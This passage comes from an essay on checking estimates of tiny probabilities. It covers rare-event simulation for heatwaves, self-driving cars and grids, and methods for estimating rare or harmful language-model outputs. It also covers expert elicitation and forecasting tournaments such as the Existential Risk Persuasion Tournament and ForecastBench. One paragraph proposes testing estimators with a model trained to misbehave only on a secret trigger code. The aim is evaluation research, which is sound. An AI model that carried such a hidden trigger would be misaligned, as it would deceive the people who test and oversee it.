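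Earlier climate studies estimated the probabilities of rarer events, with less to check the estimates against. *Computation of extreme heat waves in climate models using a large deviation algorithm* (2017) argues that models are necessary because some recent heatwaves have no precedent in several centuries of observations. *Computation of extremes values of time averaged observables in climate models* (2019) reports return periods of one to ten million years, using about as much computing as 1,000 simulated years, and the results agree with an ordinary simulation where the two overlap. *Rare event algorithm study of extreme warm summers and heat waves* (2020) reports return periods of 100,000 to a million years, with only a small overlap with ordinary simulation.

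Agreement in the overlap is useful but limited evidence. In Lancelin and colleagues' experiment, the usual measure of closeness gave reasonable results for common heatwaves but went wrong for rarer ones.

### Cars, aircraft and power grids

Kalra and Paddock's calculation that self-driving cars need hundreds of millions of test miles applies to simulated miles too, if the simulated traffic is ordinary. Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, used importance sampling to reduce the number of miles needed. They trained a neural network to decide when a nearby simulated car should make a dangerous move, such as cutting in, while all other traffic behaved as in records of real driving.

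In a basic test, the self-driving car drove 400 metres on a simulated two-lane highway. It crashed about 1.6 times in 10 million drives in ordinary traffic, and about once in 310 drives with the dangerous moves added. After Feng and colleagues weighted the crashes, the crash rate and mix of crash types matched those from 234 million ordinary drives. Those ordinary drives contained only about 37 crashes, so the benchmark rate had an error of about 16%. The new method needed an average of 91,000 drives to reach a set precision, compared with 190 million ordinary drives.

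The researchers also tried a training method that learned from traffic the network itself produced. Crashes became more frequent during training, but the resulting estimate of the crash rate was too low. As in the pump example, a sampler can produce many accidents and still miss much of the probability.

Feng and colleagues then drove a real car on two test tracks, with computer-generated traffic around it. They reached their target precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million for ordinary traffic on each.

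These comparisons show that the reweighting works, but not how often the car would crash on public roads, because the benchmark is itself a simulation. Feng and colleagues argue that it represents real driving because they built it from real driving data. But they varied only the other vehicles and the road layout, and they suggest adding conditions such as weather later.

Choosing an altered distribution is harder when a scenario has more variables. A run's weight is the product of the weights of all its altered moves, so if engineers alter thousands of moves, a few runs can end up with nearly all the weight. Feng and colleagues limit this by altering only a few moves at critical moments. *From Research to Practice* (2026) is a review that consulted people who test self-driving systems in industry. They said they already use techniques similar to subset simulation, but that scenarios with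 many variables are a key limitation.

In traffic, engineers have natural measures of how close vehicles come to colliding. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) estimates the probability that the shortest time to collision during a drive falls below a set level. For aircraft, the measure can be the distance between two planes, and *Efficient estimation of probability of conflict between air traffic using Subset Simulation* (2016) uses splitting to estimate the probability of a conflict. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) names aircraft collision avoidance as one of the main applications of importance sampling.

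A power grid can fail in a cascade, when the loss of one line overloads others. *The impact of a network split on cascading failure processes* (2017) notes that blackouts are so rare and grids so large that plain simulation may be infeasible, and that importance sampling and splitting can help. It also objects that such simulations give little physical insight into what causes a severe blackout. This seems too harsh for splitting in general, which produces complete examples of the event. For example, Lancelin and colleagues could see the air pressure pattern three days before the simulated French heatwaves. But a set of examples doesn't show which features make a grid fragile.

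### Simulating with a world model

All these methods check whether a calculation is right given the simulator. Suppose a guardrail's world model treats the two chlorine sensors and the operator at the waterworks as independent, an assumption that made the estimate a thousand times too low in the fault tree example. A well-designed sampler could still confirm the world model's figure to within 10% in perhaps a few thousand runs, but that 10% would cover only the error in the calculation, not the error from assuming independence.

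A learned world model may also do worse than a conventional simulator in the tail, as the AI weather model did. For the waterworks, engineers could reduce this problem by using the world model to steer a physical simulation of the pumps and pipes. No comparable simulator exists for many other actions an AI agent might take, such as sending a persuasive message to a plant operator.

### Finding new routes and checking the levels

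A sampler can still find failures that nobody had listed. In one of Feng and colleagues' simulations, three cars boxed in the self-driving car and caused a crash. Engineers can check whether such a crash could really happen. If it could, they can add it to a fault tree, and if it couldn't, they have found a fault in the simulator. They can also sample around every route to failure they know. In the pump example, drawing half the values from a distribution centred on 5 and half from one centred on −4.5 gives the right total with an error of about 10% from 1,000 draws.

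Arief and colleagues offer some protection against unknown routes to failure. They train a neural network on a first set of runs to mark out a region that contains all the failures, then estimate the probability of that whole region. The region also includes some safe cases, so the result is an upper bound on the failure probability. They report that, for a simulated self-driving car following another vehicle, about 400 seconds of computing was enough to assess whether the crash rate was below one in 100 million, compared with 3.7 months for plain simulation.

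The bound is guaranteed only if any condition more extreme than a failure is also a failure. That is plausible when the danger comes from a car ahead braking too hard. It could be false at the waterworks if a sudden overdose triggers the automatic shut-off but a slow one does not. The region also can't include failures that the simulator can't produce.

Engineers can test the simulator by comparing it with records at the intermediate levels of a splitting run. With ten levels of 25% each, the 5,000 days of chlorine readings should contain about 1,250 days above the first level, 20 above the fourth and five above the fifth. If the counts are very different, engineers will know long before an accident that the simulator is wrong. Beyond the fifth level there are almost no records to compare. If each of the last five steps has a true probability of 50% instead of 25%, the final estimate is 32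 times too low.

Operators can sometimes test the later steps by creating the intermediate state on purpose. In a test loop that supplies no homes, they could raise the chlorine to the seventh level and count how often it goes on to reach the eighth. A hundred trials would easily distinguish a 25% chance of reaching it from a 50% chance. The trials would not reveal a fault such as the misread units, which raises the chlorine from normal to dangerous in one step.

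## Testing estimators where the true probability is known

The sampler that missed the underdoses gave an estimate 13 times too low, and only someone who could work out the right answer would have noticed. Researchers can test an estimation method by building a problem with a tiny probability that they know, hiding that probability from the method, and comparing its estimate with the true value. They know the true value either because they wrote the formula that generates the data or because they worked it out using far more computing power than they allow the method.

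For example, a statistician could draw 5,000 invented daily chlorine levels from the distribution in the earlier table with a shape parameter of 0.15, which gives a one in a million chance per day of a level above 4 milligrams per litre. The statistician would estimate that chance from the 5,000 numbers alone, then repeat the exercise with new numbers. With 50 values above the cutoff, the fitted shape would fall between 0 and 0.3 nearly two thirds of the time. Even within that range, the estimates would run from 2 in 100 billion to 1.5 in 100,000. A real plant has only one record and no known true probability, so its data could not reveal this spread.

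The Extreme Value Analysis conference held a competition of this kind in 2023. The organisers generated environmental data for an imaginary country and asked teams to estimate values far beyond the data. In one task, teams used 70 years of records to estimate the level that a variable exceeds on average once in 200 years, and the organisers penalized answers that were too low much more than answers that were too high. In other tasks, teams estimated the probability that several variables, in one case fifty, would be extreme together.

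### One word after random text

Wu and Hilton (2024) built a similar test for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They fed random strings of text to three small models and, for each string, recorded which token (a word or part of a word) the model ranked as most likely to come next. The task was to estimate how often a particular token would rank first.

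Wu and Hilton took the true probabilities from the 4.3 billion runs mentioned earlier. They picked sets of 256 tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They allowed each method only 65,536 runs per token, so plain sampling would usually have given an estimate of zero.

Two of the methods use importance sampling, so they have to find inputs that produce the token. The simpler one measures how strongly each word at each position pushes the model towards the token, and samples the words with a stronger push more often. It treats the positions separately, so it can miss inputs whose words produce the token only in combination, for instance when the last two words have to match. The other method avoids this by changing one word at a time in a random walk that favours promising inputs.

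The remaining two methods extrapolate from numbers inside the model, so they don't need to find an input that produces the target. One records how far the target's score falls short of the leading token's score and fits a normal distribution to the gap. The other splits the numbers the network computes just before it chooses a token into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines each first part with every second part, so 65,536 runs give 4.3 billion combinations. An engineer could do the same with 1,000 recorded pump errors and 1,000 recorded sensor errors to get a million pairs. The method's estimate is right only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

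Both search methods did better than recombination. The normal distribution did barely better than giving the same number for every token. The simpler search did best on the smaller models and the random walk on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of words. Wu and Hilton developed the methods on four kinds of random text and tested them on four others, with similar results.

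They still see a need for methods that do not search for inputs. A model might compute a cryptographic hash of its input, which is a scrambled code. Finding an input that produces a given code would be practically impossible, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate because the codes are effectively random.

### A ranking that changes with the penalty

Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates before scoring them, in a way that would be impossible for a real event, so Parulekar and Liu scored the raw estimates on the same test. For the rarest tokens, the search methods often found no input that produced the token, and their estimates fell to zero.

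Parulekar and Liu's own method applies multilevel splitting to the numbers inside the model. It measures closeness to the event by the gap between the target's score and the highest other score, and the event happens when the target's score becomes the highest. The numbers inside the model vary smoothly, so the copies made at each level can move towards the event in small steps, which is difficult with words.

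The recombination method mostly overestimated, especially for the rarest tokens. The splitting method's estimates were closer to the true probabilities on average, but their errors varied more from token to token. When underestimates and overestimates were penalized about equally, splitting scored better on two of the three models and tied with recombination on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, recombination scored better because its errors were usually overestimates. An operator who prefers caution could instead multiply the splitting estimate by a disclosed safety factor, but the factor would have to be large because the errors vary so much.

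The splitting method draws its starting points from a distribution fitted to the model's internal numbers, so the shape of the tail matters here too. In tuning runs, the penalty was typically about five times higher with a normal distribution than with a heavier-tailed one. Someone estimating a real event would have to choose a distribution without that comparison. The method can also reach combinations of internal numbers that no text would produce.

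The true probabilities are themselves estimates. A token with a probability of one in a billion comes first only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives a relative standard error of about 48%. The test includes only tokens with a measured frequency above one in a billion, so some rarer tokens are included because their counts were high by chance. The lowest reference values are therefore probably too high on average, which would favour a method that overestimates. After removing the noisiest reference values, Parulekar and Liu found that their method's advantage was concentrated among rare events, where the reference values are least reliable.

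### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

In other tests the prompt stays the same, and the randomness comes from the model, which chooses each token by chance. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, found a much more precise way than plain sampling to get the true probability that a chosen token appears anywhere in a short text. They add up the probabilities the model gives that token at each step of a run, then average the totals over many runs. If the model gives the word "village" a chance of one in 10 million at each of ten steps, that run contributes one in a million to the average, even if the word never appears. For the rarest events they tested, the relative standard error was about 1%, whereas plain sampling would need about 100 billion runs to reach 10% for a one-in-a-billion event.

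Their method trains an altered copy of the model to produce the event more often, then corrects for the change by importance sampling. They tested it on 319 events with GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters, and Gemma-2, with about 2.6 billion. For GPT-2 events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, estimates from 128 samples were typically within a factor of 15 of the truth 95% of the time. That is impressive for so few samples, but an event estimated at one in 10 million could still have a true probability of 1.5 in a million, which is above the harm threshold.

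For a group of events in 50-token texts, the method needed about 1,100 samples to get within a factor of ten with the same reliability, while plain sampling needed about 92 million. Training the altered copy took another 38,400 texts for each event. A rival method that searches by making small changes to existing texts never produced an event rarer than about one in 100,000, even with somewhat more computing.

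More complicated events were harder to estimate. When an event required three words to appear in any order, the method had to cover every order. For the rarest such event, with a probability of about 3.7 in a million, plain sampling took only 11 times as much computation as the method, including its training. For the most common one, at 0.66%, the method took about 146 times as much computation as plain sampling. Estimates for the larger model also needed about four times as many samples as those for GPT-2 on one group of short texts.

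*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and reallocates computation while the model is writing. Suppose a model has begun 100 stories, each with a weight of 0.01, and four of them seem to be turning toxic. The method separates those four from the other 96 and continues 50 stories from each group. Each of the 50 bland stories now has a weight of 0.0192, and each of the 50 ominous ones has a weight of 0.0008, so the weights still sum to 1. If one ominous story ends up toxic, it adds 0.0008 to the estimate.

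The method groups early drafts by the model's internal numbers, because a story's first few words rarely show where it is going. Later, it switches to a toxicity score. For one prompt, the best versions came within 1% to 4% of a reference probability of about one in 80,000, while two other methods were off by 11% and 35%.

These percentages are less precise than they look. The reference value comes from about a million plain samples, which contained only about 13 toxic stories, so its standard error is about 28%. The reported estimates are averages over 40 runs, and even these averages have standard errors of about 25% or more, so the gaps between the methods could easily be due to chance. The spread of single runs is a better basis for comparing the methods. By that measure, the best version needed about half as many samples as plain sampling for the same accuracy.

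Liu and colleagues also tested two larger models, with about 7 and 8 billion parameters, on harmful requests. In the three examples they highlight for the larger model, the probability of a harmful answer was between 0.25% and 3.8%, so these events were not very rare.

| Event | Probability | Source of the reference value | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token ranked first after random text | Down to 1 in a billion | 4.3 billion plain runs | Up to about 48% |
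| Chosen token appears in a short text | Down to 1 in a billion | The model's next-token probabilities | About 1% |
| Toxic story from one prompt | 1 in 80,000 | About 1 million plain runs | About 28% |
| Harmful answer about illegal goods | 1 in 400 | 10,000 plain runs | About 20% |

### Changing the event after the estimate

In their most revealing experiment, Liu and colleagues configured each method for stories with a toxicity score of at least 5, then reused the same samples to estimate the probability of a score of at least 3. The reference probability rose from about 4 in 100,000 to 29 in 100,000. The rival methods' estimates had been within 8% for the original event but were 58% and 61% too low for the wider one. Those methods had steered the model towards very toxic stories, so their samples contained too few of the milder stories that now counted. The versions of the new method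 that used internal numbers were within 2%.

Of these tests, this one comes closest to including a mechanism that the estimator's designers had left out. However, the added stories were similar to the original ones and several times more common, so ordinary samples would include some of them. A new kind of harm might be rarer and look nothing like the old kind. Liu and colleagues prove that the method would still give an unbiased estimate of its probability, but most runs would probably return zero.

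### Lower bounds that need no reference value

A researcher can sometimes show that an estimate is too low without knowing the true probability. A common way to bound a probability is to count harmful answers in a sample and calculate a confidence interval, but if the sample contains none, the lower end of the interval is zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the exact probability that a language model assigns to any particular answer. If the three tokens of a harmful answer have probabilities of 1%, 2% and 0.5%, each given the tokens before it, the whole answer has a probability of one in a million. The true probability of a harmful answer is at least the sum of the probabilities of all the different harmful answers found.

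The search can use any shortcut, because a search that misses answers still gives a correct, though weaker, lower bound. Nazeri and colleagues count every continuation of a harmful text as harmful, so a short harmful opening can add a lot to the total.

Such a bound can show that a guardrail should have blocked an action, but it can't show that an action is safe. Any mistakes in the classifier that decides which answers are harmful carry over to the bound. It also works poorly when the probability is spread over a vast number of answers, and GPT-2 has about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of just ten tokens. But the bound could help test estimators on realistic events. If the harmful answers found have a total probability of two in a million, an estimate of one in 10 million is certainly too low, even though nobody knows the true probability.

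### What success on test cases shows about real events

Doing well on these tests shows only that a method is good at calculating the probabilities of a given model's rare outputs on given inputs. Failure is stronger evidence, because a method that returns zero for a token with a probability of one in 100 million gives no reassurance when it returns zero for a dangerous action.

The true probabilities also depend on how the inputs are chosen. Wu and Hilton drew each token independently, so most of their inputs were nonsense. Real users write coherent text, and attackers look for the inputs that do the most damage. A behaviour with a one-in-a-billion probability on random text could happen every time for someone who knows the right prompt.

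When researchers write the formula themselves, the test covers only the routes to the event that they thought of. Brute-force tests run the model billions of times, so they will include inputs that nobody foresaw, but they still cover only the model's behavior on the chosen kind of input.

The events are also unusually easy to work with. Yang and colleagues could calculate precise reference values because a chosen token either appears or doesn't, and they could guide their method with the token's own probability. Neither advantage applies to an event such as an agent deleting an important database. The researchers acknowledge that designing events that are realistic, rare and checkable is itself a research problem. Their method can also miss whole routes to the event if its warning signs don't cover them, as in the pump example.

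Researchers can also fit their methods to the test, even without meaning to. Wu and Hilton reduced this risk by holding back half of the input types. Parulekar and Liu used the same split, but the results for all eight types had already been public for more than a year. They tested only models with one to four layers, and it's unclear whether the methods would work as well on the much larger models that companies release.

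### What a harder test would contain

These studies suggest several improvements to the tests. Wu and Hilton propose drawing inputs from another language model, so that they resemble real text, and using a second model to judge complicated outcomes, such as whether a program contains a bug. The event should require several conditions at once, since Yang and colleagues found those events hardest. The definition of harm should change after the estimators have run. A tester could also train a model to misbehave only when it sees a secret code, and choose the inputs so that the code appears with an exactly known probability. Like the hash, this would defeat methods that have to find an example.

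The most useful addition to these tests would be a cause of failure that is missing from the training data. Suppose testers simulate 1,000 waterworks, and in 50 of them new software can misread the units and cause a catastrophe once in 10,000 installations. The records given to the estimators contain no such failure, and the known routes to catastrophe have a combined probability of one in 10 million. An estimator that counts only those routes will report one in 10 million for every waterworks, but the true average across all 1,000 is 5.1 in a million, about 50 times higher.

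Testing an estimator on a single hidden fault would be unfair, because an estimator with no information about the fault would give the same answer whether or not it existed. With 1,000 plants, testers can check whether the estimates are right on average. An estimator that added 5 in a million for unknown faults would pass this check, but a guardrail using it with a threshold of one in a million would block every installation, including those at the 950 safe plants. To do better, the estimator would need clues, such as a pump manual that gives the dose in different units from the software, and the test could measure how well it used them. The testers chose to put the fault in 5% of the plants, but nobody knows the corresponding figure for real waterworks.

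## Expert and forecaster estimates

There is no record of what share of real waterworks have equipment whose units new software could misread, so an operator who needed that figure would have to ask people who know the equipment. Many of the numbers in fault trees and in models of AI risk also come from expert opinion. People usually ask experts when there are no data, so expert opinion is hardest to check where people rely on it most. Researchers have therefore tested experts on related questions with known answers.

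### Cooke's classical model

The best-known method is mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model. The analyst writes roughly ten calibration questions from the experts' own field. The analyst knows the answers or will soon learn them, but the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below, respectively. These values divide the possible answers into four ranges with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

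The calibration score measures how well the true answers match those percentages. If there are *N* questions and a share *s*ᵢ of the answers falls in the range with probability *p*ᵢ, the analyst calculates

2*N* × the sum of *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ) over the four ranges.

The score is the probability that an expert whose percentages were right would get a result at least this large by chance. If a careful expert's ten answers split 1, 4, 5 and 0 across the ranges, the result is 1.5 and the score is 0.68. If an overconfident expert, whose ranges are too narrow, has answers that split 2, 3, 2 and 3, the result is 10.6 and the score is 0.014.

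The information score is higher for narrower ranges, because an expert can be well calibrated while giving ranges too wide to be useful. It compares the expert's probabilities with an even spread over all plausible values. For a quantity between 0 and 100, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, and one who answers 10, 50 and 90 scores 0.04.

An expert's weight is the product of the two scores. If the careful expert has an information score of 0.5 and the overconfident one has 2, their products are 0.34 and 0.028, so the careful expert counts about 12 times as much. The analyst also sets a minimum calibration score, below which an expert gets no weight, and chooses the minimum that gives the combined forecast the best score. The forecast for the questions without known answers is the weighted average of the experts' distributions.

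Scientists used this method throughout the long eruption on Montserrat, according to Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019).

### Tests of the weights

Experts' probability estimates need to be checked. In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate.

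It is harder to show that the weights improve the forecasts that matter, because the outcomes are rarely known. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 studies, using some of each study's calibration questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. With 80% of the questions used to set the weights, the weighted forecast had a better combined score than a simple average of the experts in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of that many wins would be about 0.1%.

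The weighted forecast's advantage over the simple average was much smaller than it had first seemed. When the same questions were used to set and test the weights, its combined score was typically 3.4 times as high. On questions held back for testing, it was 1.4 times as high. The weighted forecast was also less well calibrated on those questions, and it scored higher because its ranges were much narrower. Narrower but less well calibrated ranges may suit a cost estimate, but they are less attractive for a catastrophe, where a range that is too narrow can understate the danger.

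The decision analyst Robert Clemen first tested whether the weights worked on new questions by removing one question at a time and using the others to predict it. The weighted forecast did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng applied the same approach to 40 studies and found no significant difference.

Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question biases the test against weighting. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and the coin has landed heads and tails equally often. The experts deserve equal weights, so the combined forecast is 50%. If the tester removes one tail, the expert who favours heads gets four times the other's weight, and the combined forecast of tails for the missing toss falls to 32%. Removing a head has the reverse effect, so the method always looks worse than it is.

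This objection is sound, but the result still depends on how the tester divides the questions. The advantage was not statistically significant when only 20% to 40% of them were used to set the weights. Cooke is also defending his own method, and the test uses the same score that the weights are meant to maximize.

### Ten questions and one in a million

Even a perfect calibration score doesn't test probabilities of one in a million. Suppose two engineers estimate next month's highest chlorine level at a waterworks, and both give a median of 1 milligram per litre and a 95th percentile of 2. Their scores will be identical whatever happens. One assumes a normal distribution, which puts the chance of a level above 4 at about one in 2.5 million. The other assumes that above 2, the chance of exceeding a level *K* is proportional to *K*^(−5), which puts it at one in 640. Asking for more extreme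 values would expose the disagreement, but by the rule of three, checking a one-in-a-million value would take about three million questions, and the panels in the 33 studies answered between 7 and 17.

Analysts can test experts' judgment of rare events more directly by including small rates in the calibration questions. Experts can give low, middle and high estimates for a valve's failure rate, as they would for other quantities. If the rates can be checked against records, the scores show whether the experts' ranges for small rates are too narrow. This doesn't help with a catastrophe that has no recorded rate.

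### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, wrote that forecasting tournaments are badly suited to existential risks because feedback is slow and it is hard to find short-run questions that can substitute for long-run ones. One alternative is reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will say. This gives them a reason to think carefully about a question nobody can resolve, but it does not penalize a mistake that both groups share.

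From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on particular dangers, such as AI or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-run predictions. They answered 172 questions and had incentives to share their best arguments.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the median superforecaster put it at 9%. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. For human extinction by 2100, the median was 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025)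 reports that after four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views.

By 2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than a rule that predicts no change, or one that extends the current trend. This is partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. As with the clean records discussed earlier, a forecaster who always predicts no change looks accurate until one of these events happens.

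The largest errors concerned AI. The table gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the results that AI systems achieved.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

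Faster progress in AI raised all four results at once, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. If they were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to one. Both groups overestimated progress on capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so the forecasters were not simply too cautious about technology. The median forecasts for 2024 were 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes a year, and the true figure was 0.01 million.

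The experts were more worried about AI and less wrong about its progress. Among individuals, however, the Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about any of the long-term risks, though with only 38 questions it could have missed a weak one. It concluded that short-run accuracy provides limited evidence about whose long-run estimates to trust. More questions will resolve in 2030.

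Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI. The Institute now runs a recurring survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, and published its fifth wave in February 2026, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. The Institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Someone using the panel's forecasts could reasonably expect new AI abilities to arrive earlier than the panel predicts. They can't adjust the probability of extinction in the same way, because it also depends on what AI systems do with those abilities and whether people can stop them, which benchmark questions don't test.

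### The wording of the question

People's estimates of very small probabilities depend heavily on how the question is asked. The Institute asked 912 college graduates to give their estimates as percentages. In a follow-up, it showed people from the same sample some examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn becomes US president, and then asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X".

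| Median estimate for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Public, percentages | Public, "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

In the follow-up, the public's estimate of the probability of extinction fell by a factor of 750,000, and its estimate for extinction from AI by 600,000. The follow-up both changed the format and added the examples, so it is unclear which mattered more. People who answer in percentages may treat 1% as the smallest sensible answer, and people who have just read about lightning and presidents may feel that extinction is similarly unlikely. Neither survey reliably measures what the public believes.

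Experts and superforecasters would probably change their answers less, because they have thought about these questions before and are more used to probabilities. But the effect on the public was so large that even a much smaller effect on them would matter. If the change of wording lowered the superforecasters' estimate of 1% by a factor of 1,000, it would become one in 100,000.

The way people enter an answer also affects their estimates. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) compared an open-ended question with a visual scale from 0% to 100%, and with a version that magnified a section when people clicked on it. Both scales reduced the use of 0%, 50% and 100%, especially among people who were less comfortable with numbers. Answers given on the scales also seemed slightly more valid, judged by how they correlated with people's health behaviour and outcomes. The scales would help people who write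 0% when they mean "very unlikely", but the study did not test answers as small as one in a million.

An analyst can easily measure this problem by asking each expert the same question in both formats. If the answers differ by a factor of 1,000, at least one of them is wrong by a factor of more than 30.

### Language models as forecasters

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute also runs, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Its questions concern events that have not happened yet, so a model can't have seen the answers in training. According to Epoch AI, some questions come from prediction markets and others from databases, such as records of share prices.

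In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the gap between AI models and superforecasters had probably closed. An AI system called Cassi ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published the same month, estimated that the best professionals were still slightly ahead and that AI would reach parity in about six months.

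Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human scores came from a single round in 2024, while the AI systems kept improving. Its earlier *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* noted that the resolved questions are mostly those with the shortest horizons. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but both points are fair. The Institute has announced a new human round for autumn 2026.

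A more basic problem is that the forecasters see the market's price before they answer. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what a forecaster would score by repeating that price, on an index where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100.

| Forecaster on market questions, August 2026 | Score |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's own models without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models with the price | 68.1 |
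| Repeating the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had seen. After Dominus allowed for the number of tests, no entry, including Cassi and the superforecasters, did significantly better than that price.

Results from other tournaments are also mixed. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 placed 33rd among 1,130 people in the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, and also 33rd among the 54 who forecast on most of the questions.

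None of this tests very small probabilities. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0 or 1, but its score is based on the Brier penalty, which differs little between forecasts that close to 0 or 1.

There seems to be no published test of language models' forecasts that give real events a probability of one in 100,000 or below. The tests that Parulekar and Liu and others ran at such low probabilities concern how often a model produces a rare output, not whether its stated probability of a flood or a war is right.

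Language models have the advantage of being able to answer millions of questions cheaply. Testers could generate questions from databases, such as whether a given share will lose half its value tomorrow, and check whether events that a model puts at one in 100,000 happen about that often. Testers could also check whether the model's answers change between percentages and "1 in X", as the public's did. Such a test would cover only events that databases record, and a single market crash could produce thousands of them.

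### When forecasters agree

Averaging several forecasts usually improves accuracy. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Averaging helps because errors cancel, so it helps less when forecasters share sources. If the errors of *n* forecasters have the same variance and a pairwise correlation of *ρ*, their average is as accurate as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, the average of ten forecasters is as accurate as that of about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more forecasters cannot raise that number above two.

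Of 531 sets of AI forecasts on ForecastBench, Dominus found 77 that had a correlation above 0.95 with the market price. Counting these as separate confirmation of the price would mostly be counting the price again. Experts' shared reading is harder to measure. If ten engineers learned from the same manual that a pump cannot deliver an overdose, their agreement is little more evidence than the manual alone.

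Disagreement between groups gives firmer information about error than agreement does, because it sets a minimum for how wrong at least one group must be. If one group puts the probability of extinction from AI at 3% and another at 0.38%, at least one is wrong by a factor of 2.8 or more, whatever the true probability is. Anyone who can't show which group is better therefore has no basis for claiming that such estimates are accurate to within a factor of two.

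When an operator receives conflicting estimates of a tiny probability, the choice of average can determine the decision. Suppose one engineer puts the chance that an installation causes a catastrophe at one in 10,000, and another puts it at one in a billion. The ordinary average is about one in 20,000. The geometric mean, which is the square root of their product, is about one in 3 million. The harmonic mean, which gives the most weight to the smallest number, is about one in 500 million. A guardrail with a harm threshold of one in a million would block the installation if it used the ordinary average and allow it if it used either of the others.

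If the operator thinks each engineer is equally likely to be right, the laws of probability require the ordinary average. There is also some evidence against the harmonic mean. Colson and Cooke explain that averaging experts' low, middle and high values, a common way to combine their ranges, amounts to taking a harmonic mean of their probability densities. The resulting forecasts failed a calibration test at the 5% level in 18 of the 33 studies because they were overconfident.

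The ordinary average also has a drawback, because one pessimist can determine the result. If nine engineers estimate a probability of one in a billion and a tenth estimates one in 10,000, the average is about one in 100,000, and the guardrail still blocks the installation. The operator then needs to know whether the tenth engineer has noticed a route to harm that the others missed, and can't learn this from a calibration score.

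## Allowing for the chance that the model is wrong

The nine engineers who agree on one in a billion may all rely on the same argument, and that argument may be wrong. Their figure is the probability of a catastrophe if the analysis behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that also counts the chance that it isn't:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if the argument is flawed) × P(flawed).

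Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose also that its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The case where the argument is sound adds about one in a billion to the total probability, and the case where it is flawed adds one in a million, so the total is about a thousand times the report's figure. If the report had said one in a trillion, or even "impossible", the total would still be about one in a million.

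A flaw could also mean that the report overstated the danger. But an estimate of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion, while it can rise by far more. For the same reason, the correction matters a lot for tiny probabilities and hardly at all for a forecast of 10%.

### How often arguments fail

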